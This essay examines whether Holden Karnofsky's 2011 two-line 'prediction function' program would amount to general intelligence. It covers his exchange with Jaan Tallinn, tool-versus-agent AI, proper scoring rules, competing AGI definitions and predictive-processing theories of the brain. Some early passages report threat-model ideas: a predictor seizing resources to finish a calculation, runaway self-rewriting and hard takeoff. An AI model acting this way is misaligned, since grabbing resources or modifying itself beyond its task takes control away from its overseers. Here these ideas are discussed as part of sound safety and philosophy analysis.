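# Would a Human-Level Prediction Function on Better Hardware Be General Intelligence?

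## A 2011 proposal for a program that only predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. One of the simplest proposals for reaching it is that prediction is enough. A prediction function takes data, and possibly an action that someone might take, and returns probabilities for what happens next. People can do this to some degree. For example, a driver expects the car ahead to brake, and a doctor expects a drug to bring down a fever. Under this proposal, a computer that predicted as well as people do, but with faster hardware and more data, would already be generally intelligent. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the idea this way in an email of 13 May 2011 and illustrated it with a two-line program.

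### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

The email followed a question from supporters of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted to know what GiveWell thought of donating to it. The institute's staff feared that a future AGI would have goals at odds with human ones, and they hoped to work out how to build a "friendly" one first. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed them in February 2011 and accepted several of their more controversial views, including that an unfriendly AGI could threaten human existence, but doubted that they had the right team or approach. Karnofsky told them the best next step would be a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was now a donor. According to the staff, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal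 to the institute's ideas and had not found one.

The two spoke by phone on 10 May, joined by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They continued by email until 24 June and then agreed to publish the whole exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Much of the call was about a "hard takeoff", a jump to superhuman machine intelligence that happens too fast for people to react. Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers could have it report the results and leave people to act on them. Tallinn replied that the calculation itself might do harm, for instance if the machine took over resources to finish it, and that side effects are especially hard to rule out in a system that rewrites its own source code. Karnofsky thought this meant the institute also had to assume that the takeoff would come from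 a program rewriting itself.

When Karnofsky and Tallinn returned to the subject two days later, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Once people had figured out how to get a computer to do arithmetic, computers surpassed them almost immediately, without having to rewrite their own code. The machines followed procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. Prediction might work the same way. If people understood well enough how to turn data into predictions, they could program a computer to do it, and it would at once predict far better than they do.

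The comparison works only if people first understand how humans make predictions. A schoolchild can write out the steps of long division, but nobody in 2011 could write out the steps by which a person guesses what a friend will say next. Karnofsky presented this understanding as a condition and called the scenario only one possibility, but there was a reason to prefer it. A chess program can learn by trial and error because its makers know the rules and can simulate the game. Karnofsky thought a program would need a perfect simulation of the entire real world to learn general intelligence that way, which seemed infeasible. Human intelligence had already come from millions of years of trial and error in evolution, and people could copy the result.

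Tallinn had not considered this scenario before. He asked how powerful such a system could be (could it program computers better than people can?) and whether its algorithm would be any easier to devise than a self-improving program that its makers could start and then leave alone. The next day he proposed three possibilities. The system might be unable to predict the effects of changes to its own code, in which case it would be no more powerful than its creators. It might predict them and make the changes, which would be the familiar scenario of runaway self-improvement. Or it might be able to improve itself but not do so because of some protective mechanism. Karnofsky broadly agreed but did not see why the last case needed a mechanism, and sent the program to show that it didn't.

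### The two lines

```
$prediction = prediction_function ($data, $hypothetical_action);
print $prediction;
```

The dollar signs mark variables, which are names for stored values. `$data` is all the information the program can use. In a later email, Karnofsky described it as a fixed dataset, larger than any human could process, and neither line of code collects more. `$hypothetical_action` is an action a person might take, such as giving a patient a certain dose or building a bridge to a certain design. The user supplies it, and the program cannot carry it out. The `print` statement displays the answer on the screen, and then the program ends.

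Everything difficult is inside `prediction_function`. Karnofsky pictured it as a mathematical formula that takes digital representations of the action and the data and produces a prediction. He expected people to arrive at it by imitating the human version and running it in a "pure" form, with fewer distractions and better hardware. A longer program, the planning loop, followed five days after the two-line one. It runs the function on every possible action and reports the best, but Karnofsky held that the prediction function was still the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn complained that, because the two had by then agreed to treat the system as a full AGI, the function had become "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. Tallinn meant problems of safety, but the complaint applies just as well to capability, since the two lines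 show what goes into the function and what comes out, but not how anyone would write it.

In a single sentence of the email, Karnofsky wrote that if the function were as good an algorithm as the one humans implement, ran on better hardware and had more data, "this would seem to be an AGI". Karnofsky added that it would be enormously dangerous, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. Most of the later emails discuss that danger and what it implied for the institute, but they sometimes return to capability. Tallinn, for example, suspected that the system would turn out to be a narrow AI, well below human level in some crucial respect.

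Neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn thought the scenario likely overall. Karnofsky expected that if an AGI appeared suddenly, it would probably take this form, but he thought it more likely that specialised AI systems would overtake the institute's work first, or that the whole framework of the discussion was wrong. Tallinn put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first AGI would be of this type, have no side effects and never help anyone build another type of AGI.

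### From the two lines to "tool" AI

A year later, in May 2012, Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. In one of his objections, he turned the emailed idea into a distinction between "tools" and "agents". His model of a tool was Google Maps, a comparison that had already come up in the emails. The software considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice.

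In Karnofsky's description, a tool calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the data it has, and then summarises that calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. An agent does the same calculation and then executes the action. The same software can often run either way. IBM's quiz program Watson gave its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky argued that practically all software could run as a tool, so people should expect the same of AGI. Karnofsky also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence inherently consists of considering possible actions and scoring each one before acting.

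The two-line program answers a question about one action that the user has already thought of. A tool in this sense must also come up with the action, and the essay includes that step in its first instruction, where it is easy to overlook. Luke Muehlhauser and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of the institute, had published replies by September 2012.

Karnofsky later partly changed position, and explained why in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation Karnofsky had helped to set up. One reason was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by making actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. Karnofsky now thought this method might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, though the tool approach still had some potential. The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent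 AIs*, goes further and argues that tools will also be less intelligent than agents. An agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so with enough experience it should do at least as well. Where actions help, it should do better, because it can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next, while the 2011 program has a fixed dataset and can make none of these choices.

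### How to score a prediction

To say that a program predicts as well as people do, one needs a way to score predictions. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a probabilistic forecast as a probability distribution over the possible outcomes. Each outcome gets a number, and the numbers add up to one. For rain tomorrow a single number is enough, since whatever the forecaster does not give to rain goes to no rain. The standard penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

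log loss = −log p(what happened)

Suppose one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.5, and it rains. With natural logarithms, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.22 and the second's is 0.69, where lower is better. If it had stayed dry, the first forecaster's penalty would have been 1.61, because they gave that outcome a probability of only 0.2, and the second's would still have been 0.69. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

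A single day is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters are judged by their average penalty over many days. If it rains on 80% of days, a forecaster who always says 0.8 has an average penalty of about 0.50, compared with 0.69 for one who always says 0.5 and 0.93 for one who always says 0.99. Log loss therefore penalises overconfidence as well as underconfidence. Waghmare and Ziegel call a rule "strictly proper" if forecasters get their lowest expected penalty only by stating the probabilities they believe, and log loss is such a rule. All strictly proper rules rank the true distribution first, but different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders, even with unlimited data. The meaning of "as good as the human one" therefore depends on which rule is used.

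The 2011 program also needs conditional probabilities, because it has to forecast what follows *if* someone takes an action. The probability of B given A is the share of the A cases in which B happens too:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If rain follows 30 of 40 cloudy mornings and 5 of 60 clear ones, the probability of rain is 35/100, or 0.35, but given a cloudy morning it is 30/40, or 0.75. The natural reading of the program's output is P(outcome | data, action), the probability of an outcome given the data and an action. Waghmare and Ziegel prove that a strictly proper scoring rule also rewards correct conditional probabilities, but the guarantee covers only conditions that occur. If nobody ever takes an action, a forecast of its outcome cannot be scored with log loss.

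### The argument as four premises

Karnofsky never set the argument out step by step. To get from the two lines to general intelligence, it needs something like the following.

1. **Human general intelligence rests on an algorithm that turns data into predictions.** Karnofsky came close to treating this as a definition, and in one email glossed general intelligence as "predictive intelligence in every domain". The premise is false if people's reasoning depends on abilities that no such algorithm contains.

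2. **That algorithm, on better hardware with more data, would predict at least as well as people in every domain.** This is the step that the comparison with arithmetic supports. A single domain where people stayed ahead, however fast the machine and however large its dataset, would refute it.

3. **Whoever can predict the outcome of any action can find a way to any achievable goal.** Karnofsky relied on this in warning that the program would help its users get whatever they wanted. It fails if some goals are within reach but the actions that lead to them are too hard to find, even for someone who can check the outcome of every action they think of.

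4. **A system that provides this is generally intelligent.** The premise is false if general intelligence includes some ability that such a system could still lack.

The argument could most easily do without its premise about human intelligence. Karnofsky wrote of an algorithm as good as the human one, which need not be the same algorithm. In 2011 a commenter on *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, a LessWrong post about the exchange, observed that much of the progress in machine prediction had not obviously come from reverse-engineering people, and that machines already far exceeded people at chess and weather prediction. If engineers reached human-level prediction in every domain by another method, the program would work just as well, however the brain works.

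## What would count as general intelligence

The argument's fourth premise is that a system is generally intelligent if it can find a way to any achievable goal. Whether that is true depends on what "generally intelligent" means, and definitions vary widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists one that requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's, and another that requires a machine to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Karnofsky and Tallinn ran into this problem in 2011.

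### Tallinn's dilemma

In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn published, Tallinn asked on 25 May whether the planning loop would need a "full blown oracle" (a system that answers questions) inside it to qualify as an AGI. He reasoned that if the program could not answer a question that an oracle could, it would predict badly wherever the answer mattered. For example, a forecast of a software company's sales depends partly on what its programmers can write.

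The next day he turned this into a dilemma. Either the program was a narrow AI, far below human level in some crucial ability such as programming or predicting people, or it was a full oracle that only looked limited because the two of them had pictured it working on narrow problems. A narrow AI is not an AGI, and although a full oracle may be one, its prediction function has to contain much that nobody would ordinarily call prediction.

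Karnofsky's answers made Tallinn think the program was narrow. Karnofsky had written that it could easily be intelligent enough to create all-powerful weapons and cure every disease, but not intelligent enough to improve its own prediction algorithm. Tallinn replied on 13 June that such a program could not write software, or predict what individual people would do in fields where they were better than it was.

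Karnofsky disagreed that programming skill was the main obstacle to improving the algorithm. He suggested that perhaps nobody, however intelligent, could improve on what evolution had produced without trial and error on a similar scale. He also thought it might be impossible to predict individual people precisely, since people are much smarter than insects and still cannot predict exactly what a given insect will do.

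So a system could fail at both tasks without being narrow. But this does not answer Tallinn's earlier question of whether good predictions require every other ability. That depends on how detailed the predictions have to be. A beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to predict the moves. A system could predict that a team of programmers will fix a fault by Friday without knowing how to fix it. To predict the corrected code, it would more or less have to be able to program.

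On 21 June Tallinn dropped the objection and proposed that they assume from then on that the system was a full AGI, able to perform every intellectual task better than the best human teams, including programming itself. This was reasonable in an argument about the institute, but it assumes the conclusion Karnofsky had argued for, and so settles the fourth premise by definition. Anything that performs every intellectual task that well is generally intelligent, whether or not it has a prediction function inside. Testing the premise requires definitions written without this program in mind.

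### Achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most precise definition. It condenses psychologists' definitions, most of which describe someone who interacts with their surroundings and succeeds at something, into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is:

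Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, or more exactly its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next action in view of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, in view of everything so far and the agent's latest action.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The sign Σ means that one adds up the results for all of them.
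- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Because of the factor 2^(−K(μ)), each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

An environment μ has the same form as the prediction function in the two-line 2011 program. Both take a history and an action and return probabilities for what comes next, so a perfect prediction function would be a copy of μ. But the formula scores π, the rule that chooses actions, and the program has no such rule, so its user chooses the actions.

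Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. At the bottom of the slide, an agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn whatever it does, and earns sixteen times the reward for resting on that turn. (All rewards halve with every turn, which keeps the total below 1.) Over the first two turns, resting twice earns about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding earns 0.25. The 2011 program could predict these rewards perfectly, but it could not plan or act. To earn the 0.25, it would need a user to ask about climbing as well as resting, look two turns ahead and then climb.

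A program that only predicts does better on tests without actions. In the C-Test, created by the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo, test-takers continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes more than an "insightful spectator". AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score under their formula, contains an ideal predictor but also searches for the best action.

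The planning loop chooses an action, so it could have a score if someone carried out the action it reported. If the loop worked for every goal, the fourth premise would follow almost directly from Legg and Hutter's definition. Under that definition, most of the doubt about the argument concerns the third premise, that prediction is enough to find the right actions.

The measure has well-known weaknesses. No computer can calculate K exactly, so any real score is an approximation. The score also depends on which programming language, loosely speaking, one uses to measure program length. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the few at or below 100 almost completely determine the result. The formula also has no threshold for general intelligence. Hutter (2012) argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*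 that intelligence comes in degrees and that any cut-off would be arbitrary. He and Legg did not know how high a person would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The formula therefore cannot show that a system has reached human level, but it can only score a system that has a policy.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. Legg and Hutter also count fast learning toward intelligence, but not efficient use of computing power. They point out that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

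One of the advantages Karnofsky gave the program was a larger dataset. More data may improve its predictions, but if it needs more data than a person does to predict equally well, it is less intelligent by Chollet's definition. If the function were as good as the human algorithm, it would learn to predict from as little data as people do, and would meet that definition to that extent. But it could not show that it had learned to do anything else. The newest version of Chollet's test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games, which the program could not play because it only makes predictions.

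### Matching people across many tasks

Most other definitions compare AI systems with people. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system's performance against that of adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think "competent AGI" comes closest to most earlier definitions of AGI. In 2023 they placed ChatGPT one level lower, at "emerging", which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.

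They rate autonomy separately. Its highest level, according to the newsletter Import AI (2023), is a fully autonomous "AI as an Agent", but a system can be an AGI without reaching that level. It also doesn't have to be in use, as long as it has shown that it can do the tasks. This helps the case for counting the 2011 program as an AGI, since it never acts on its own. Earlier definitions were often stricter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that includes "autonomous self-control", from a 2007 book that made the term AGI more widely used.

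Whether the program is general is harder to say, because it depends on whether one counts tasks by subject or by activity. The program makes predictions about medicine, engineering, politics and every other subject, but predicting is all it does. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed testing for AGI with tasks such as writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. A user could ask the 2011 program what a finished piece of software would do when run, but someone else would have to write the software. Morris and colleagues also want an AGI to ask a person for clarification when needed, whereas the 2011 program prints its answer and stops.

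*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise Morris and colleagues for classifying systems only as "narrow" or "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The program would be easier to place on a scale like this, but it would still be unclear whether predictions about medicine and bridges are varied tasks or the same one.

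### Scoring human abilities one by one

Another approach is to break human intelligence into parts and test each one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Tallinn and Marcus, defines an AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It lists ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of work on cognitive tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and a system needs 100% to be an AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, then new, scored 57%.

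| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

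Some of the questions would suit the 2011 program very well, such as "What happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete?", which already asks for a prediction. The sample question on planning asks for an itinerary, given the number of days to spend in each of three European cities, the available flights and the dates for meeting a friend. The program could predict what would go wrong with a user's itinerary, but it could not draw one up. It would also have trouble with writing, listing as many uses of a pencil as possible, and generating images and speech. Together with planning, these are worth 16% of the score. Storing new memories is worth another 10%, and the program cannot do that because its dataset is fixed. By this rough count, it would score at most 74%, even if its predictions were perfect.

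Planning is worth only 1%, so a system could score 99% without being able to plan at all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can hide serious failures. They write that a system with 90% overall but nothing for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that their definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it, which is the only way the 2011 program can perform. The paper also questions whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines.

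Planning is harder to overlook in the framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. The framework also has ten parts, which they call faculties, but they compare a system with a representative sample of adults on each one and recommend no overall total. They had not yet scored any real systems. One faculty, executive functions, includes setting goals, planning and suppressing habitual responses. Another, generation, covers producing words and movements but not deciding which ones to produce. They expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do, although they say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. The 2011 program has no goals and makes no plans, and more accurate predictions would not change that.

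### Doing valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "highly autonomous" rule out the 2011 program and the planning loop, which only reports. Morris and colleagues object that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence have no clear economic value, and that legal or ethical obstacles can stop a capable system from earning anything. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent.

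It is also unclear whether the program or its user should get credit for the work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and several months to turn the money into $1 million. An investor who could ask the 2011 program about every possible trade would probably succeed, but the investor would have thought of the trades. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, and accept that this is a little like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The 2011 program's missing component is a person. Morris and colleagues use the category "General Non-AI" for systems that get their generality from people, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which sends small tasks to human workers.

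### Two hard cases

A paralysed medical expert who can only answer questions in writing, using an eye-tracking device, cannot examine a patient or pick up a syringe, but few people would call her less intelligent for that. Most of the definitions agree. For Legg and Hutter, any signal that an agent sends counts as an action, so her written answers do too. Morris and colleagues do not require physical tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", though she would still lose a few points on their tests, which cover the quality of a system's voice and how fast it can draw circles with a mouse. Only OpenAI's definition leaves her case in doubt, because it is unclear whether someone who depends on others to carry out her advice is highly autonomous. The 2011 program's inability to act is therefore a weak reason for denying that it is intelligent.

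However, the expert can do much that the program cannot. When a doctor asks her how to treat a patient, she can name a drug the doctor had not considered, or ask for another blood test first. If she answered only questions of the form "what happens if I do X?", the doctor would have to suggest drugs one at a time, and she would describe what each would do. The patient would then get the right drug only if the doctor thought of it.

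She is still as intelligent as before, because she could propose the drug if she wanted to. Whether the 2011 program could do so depends on what is inside the prediction function. The doctor might get around the restriction by asking, "What happens if I write to the best specialist in the country?" A detailed enough prediction would include the specialist's reply, and the reply would name the drug. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about text compression, which is mathematically equivalent to prediction. They write that a program that could compress human dialogue extremely well could also pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by written conversation. But the doctor still has to think of asking about the specialist, and a prediction of the specialist's advice will be no better than the advice itself, so it won't include a cure that no specialist knows.

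The table below shows whether the two-line program would count as general intelligence under each definition, assuming the prediction function is at least as good as people in every domain.

| Definition | Is the 2011 program an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | No | It has no policy, and the user chooses every action. The definition also sets no threshold. |
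| Chollet: efficiency at acquiring new skills | In part | It would learn to predict as efficiently as people, but could show no other skill. |
| Morris and colleagues: skilled human level on a wide range of tasks | Probably not | It does not need autonomy, but it can only assess work that someone else has produced. |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities of a well-educated adult | No | It would lose about a quarter of the points, and an AGI needs all of them. |
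| Burnell and colleagues: a profile of ten faculties | No | It sets no goals and makes no plans. |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | No | It is not autonomous. |

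## Whether human reasoning is a prediction algorithm

Karnofsky expected people to build the prediction function by imitating the one in their own heads. The first premise is therefore a claim about the brain, that human general intelligence rests on an algorithm that turns data into predictions. Several theories in neuroscience hold something similar. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm, proposed a "memory-prediction framework" in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. In this framework, the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, stores sequences of patterns and recalls them to predict what it will sense next. If someone moves the handle of a front door by a few centimetres, the owner will notice on reaching for it, even without having thought about the handle. Hawkins concluded that the brain constantly makes such predictions and that intelligence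 is built on them.

Part of this premise is widely accepted. Even Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who criticizes the broader prediction theories, agrees in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023) that the cortex predicts incoming sensations and learns from its errors. For example, someone who expects a falling ball to bounce and sees that it doesn't will expect something different next time. But the premise holds only if prediction accounts for all of human reasoning, including how people decide what to do.

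### How errors pass between levels

Predictive coding is a more detailed theory of how the brain might do this. In this theory, a stack of levels produces perception. The lowest levels process edges and patches of light, and the highest process things like faces and furniture. Each moment of perception goes roughly as follows.

1. A higher level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below.
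2. The lower level compares the prediction with the signal it actually receives.
3. It sends up only the difference, which is the prediction error. If the prediction was right, it sends up almost nothing.
4. The higher level adjusts its estimate to reduce the error and sends down a new prediction.

Suppose the higher level predicts a brightness of 5 for a spot and the signal is 8, so the error is 3. If the higher level corrects its estimate by half of the error each time, its next predictions are 6.5 and 7.25, and the error shrinks to 1.5 and then 0.75. The connections between the levels also change, but more slowly, so that similar scenes cause smaller errors later.

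This scheme is attractive because the brain needs to send very little information upward. The philosopher Colin Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, points out a drawback, using the example of opening the front door and finding an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that the prediction was wrong, the higher levels have to try one guess after another. If it specifies exactly how the elephant differs from what was expected, it takes as much capacity as a description of the elephant, so the brain saves nothing. Klein accepts that predictive coding works well in particular places, such as a model of early vision by Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard that learns an efficient way to represent typical scenes. But this success doesn't guarantee that the whole brain works the same way, especially since several rounds of guessing would take too long when a lion is approaching.

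### Action as a way to be right

Predictive coding, like the two-line program, explains predictions but not actions. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle covers both. It holds that living things keep their long-run "surprise" low, where surprise is the log loss of a creature's own model on what it senses. A brain usually cannot calculate it directly, since that would mean adding up every possible cause of a sensation, so it reduces free energy instead, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula:

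F = D_KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here *o* is what the creature observes, *s* is the hidden cause, q(s) is the creature's beliefs about that cause, and p(s | o) is the beliefs it ought to have after the observation. D_KL measures how much the two sets of beliefs differ and is never negative. The last term is the surprise.

Suppose a walker hears a rustle in a hedge that only a cat or the wind could have caused. Before the rustle, the walker gave the cat a probability of 0.2 and the wind 0.8. A cat would make such a noise 90% of the time and the wind 10%, so the probability of a rustle was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the surprise is 1.35. If the walker's beliefs stay the same, the free energy is 1.86. If the walker raises the probability of a cat to 0.69, the correct probability given the rustle, the free energy drops to 1.35. Changing beliefs cannot lower it further, because the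 noise has already happened.

In active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, a person can remove a prediction error by making the prediction true. A thirsty person predicts that they are drinking a glass of water, senses that they are not, and picks up the glass to drink. If this is right, the first premise holds in a very strong form, because prediction would explain even the choice of actions, which the 2011 program leaves to its user.

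### The dark room

The dark-room problem is the objection that if creatures only want to predict well, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss it in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), where Friston replies that surprise depends on the creature's model. A dark room has a low H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations themselves, but what matters is H(s | m), their average unpredictability for a creature with model *m*. Someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty is surprised, even though there is very little to look at. Animals that evolved in caves stay in the dark because they expect it, but people don't expect it, so they leave. Many of these expectations concern the body. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* mentions innate ones that make animals avoid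 low blood sugar and dehydration.

Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, psychologists at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that this is not enough. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the person dies. People would leave to eat, but the theory's defenders have to show that prediction error makes them leave. A person can remove any mismatch between a prediction and the world by changing either one, and giving up the prediction is often easier than finding water. Some predictions, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", may be impossible to revise, but people on hunger strike or observing a religious fast seem to revise predictions of this kind.

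Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that there is no essential difference between a goal and a prediction. In their view, some predictions are optimistic and have high "precision", meaning that the brain gives them a lot of weight. An animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar throughout a famine, and this expectation drives it to look for food. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily gets more weight than the bodily one.

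Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answered by imagining a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies nutrients and a thermostat keeps the occupant comfortable. Most people would still want to leave. One could add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes to explain this, but a prediction is optimistic only because it matches what someone wants. They also noted that people often try to prevent what they predict. A person who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch. If predictions drove actions as the theory requires, this prediction should make the person drink more.

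Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that a creature that wants to avoid errors over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, even if exploring them causes more errors at first. Their formula for expected free energy therefore rewards actions that bring information. In an interview quoted by Slate Star Codex, Friston gives the example of turning on the lights when we enter a dark room. This reply accounts for curiosity better than the other one does. But Seth and colleagues concede that it may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry. It is also hard to see how it would explain Sun and Firestone's example of a terminally ill patient who takes one last exciting trip.

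The built-in expectations make the mathematics work, but they are goals described as expectations. Suppose food is so scarce that an animal eats enough on only 5% of days. If it predicts a full stomach with probability 0.95 every day, its average log loss is about 2.85, compared with 0.20 for an accurate forecast. A good prediction function would drop the expectation, but a starving animal needs to keep it. Acting on the expectation may eventually make it true, but the animal holds it because it is useful, and would hold it on the same evidence even if food never came.

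Work within the theory makes the same separation. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes active inference with and without "prior preferences", and finds that they change what counts as the minimum of free energy. The agent's model comes to fit the world without these preferences, and adding them makes the agent also act to get the sensations it prefers. In *I don't get it, what does FEP/Active Inference give you*, a defender of the theory says that a goal is a probability distribution over future observations. A goal can legitimately be written that way, but the 2011 program's function returns what will probably happen and doesn't mark any outcomes as ones to bring about.

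The free-energy principle may also be impossible to prove wrong. Friston accepts that it contains a deliberate tautology, like the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. Thornton imagines four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise, that see the same pink blob. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, one does nothing, one wanders off and settles in front of a tartan flag, and one recognises an elephant and flees. They differ only in how they assign probabilities. Friston answers that evolution would select the robot with the lowest average free energy for its environment. If so, most of the explanation of human intelligence lies in what evolution selected, which the principle does not supply. In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein concludes that the principle might avoid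 the dark-room problem only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of the world.

### A learner with a separate source of goals

Byrnes makes a more basic objection, that people can want something without expecting it, or expect it without wanting it. He compares a thermostat with a supercomputer that forecasts the weather. The supercomputer and the cortex are useful for planning because they model the future. The thermostat has no such model, although one can describe it as "predicting" a constant temperature and switching on the heater to make the prediction true.

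Byrnes also argues that learning to predict and learning to act need different algorithms. After a failed prediction, a learner observes the correct answer in full detail and almost at once, but after a failed action, it has to try other actions to find out what works better, as in reinforcement learning. This counts against the premise more directly than the dark room does, because if Byrnes is right, the human algorithm includes at least one component that isn't a prediction algorithm.

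The brain does seem to learn from reward. In well-known experiments by the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, a monkey's dopamine neurons fired when it got juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and if the juice failed to come, they fired less than usual. This resembles a quantity from reinforcement learning, the reward prediction error. Leaving out a factor that gives later rewards less weight, it is:

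δ = r + V(after) − V(before)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and V is the total reward the animal expects from then on. If the animal expects 2 units of reward, finds 5 and expects nothing more, δ is +3, and it becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If it finds nothing, δ is −2. The formula contains a prediction, but that prediction covers only how good things will be and cannot determine what is good.

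Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem is largely fixed at birth and sends out rewards and other training signals. The learning subsystems of people and squirrels are built in much the same way, but different training signals lead people to learn to deceive each other and squirrels to learn to bury nuts.

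An inborn system cannot come with information about things that people learn later. For example, a scientist may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a colleague they admire, but the brainstem has no concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors learn to predict how the steering subsystem will react, and so link learned ideas to inborn responses.

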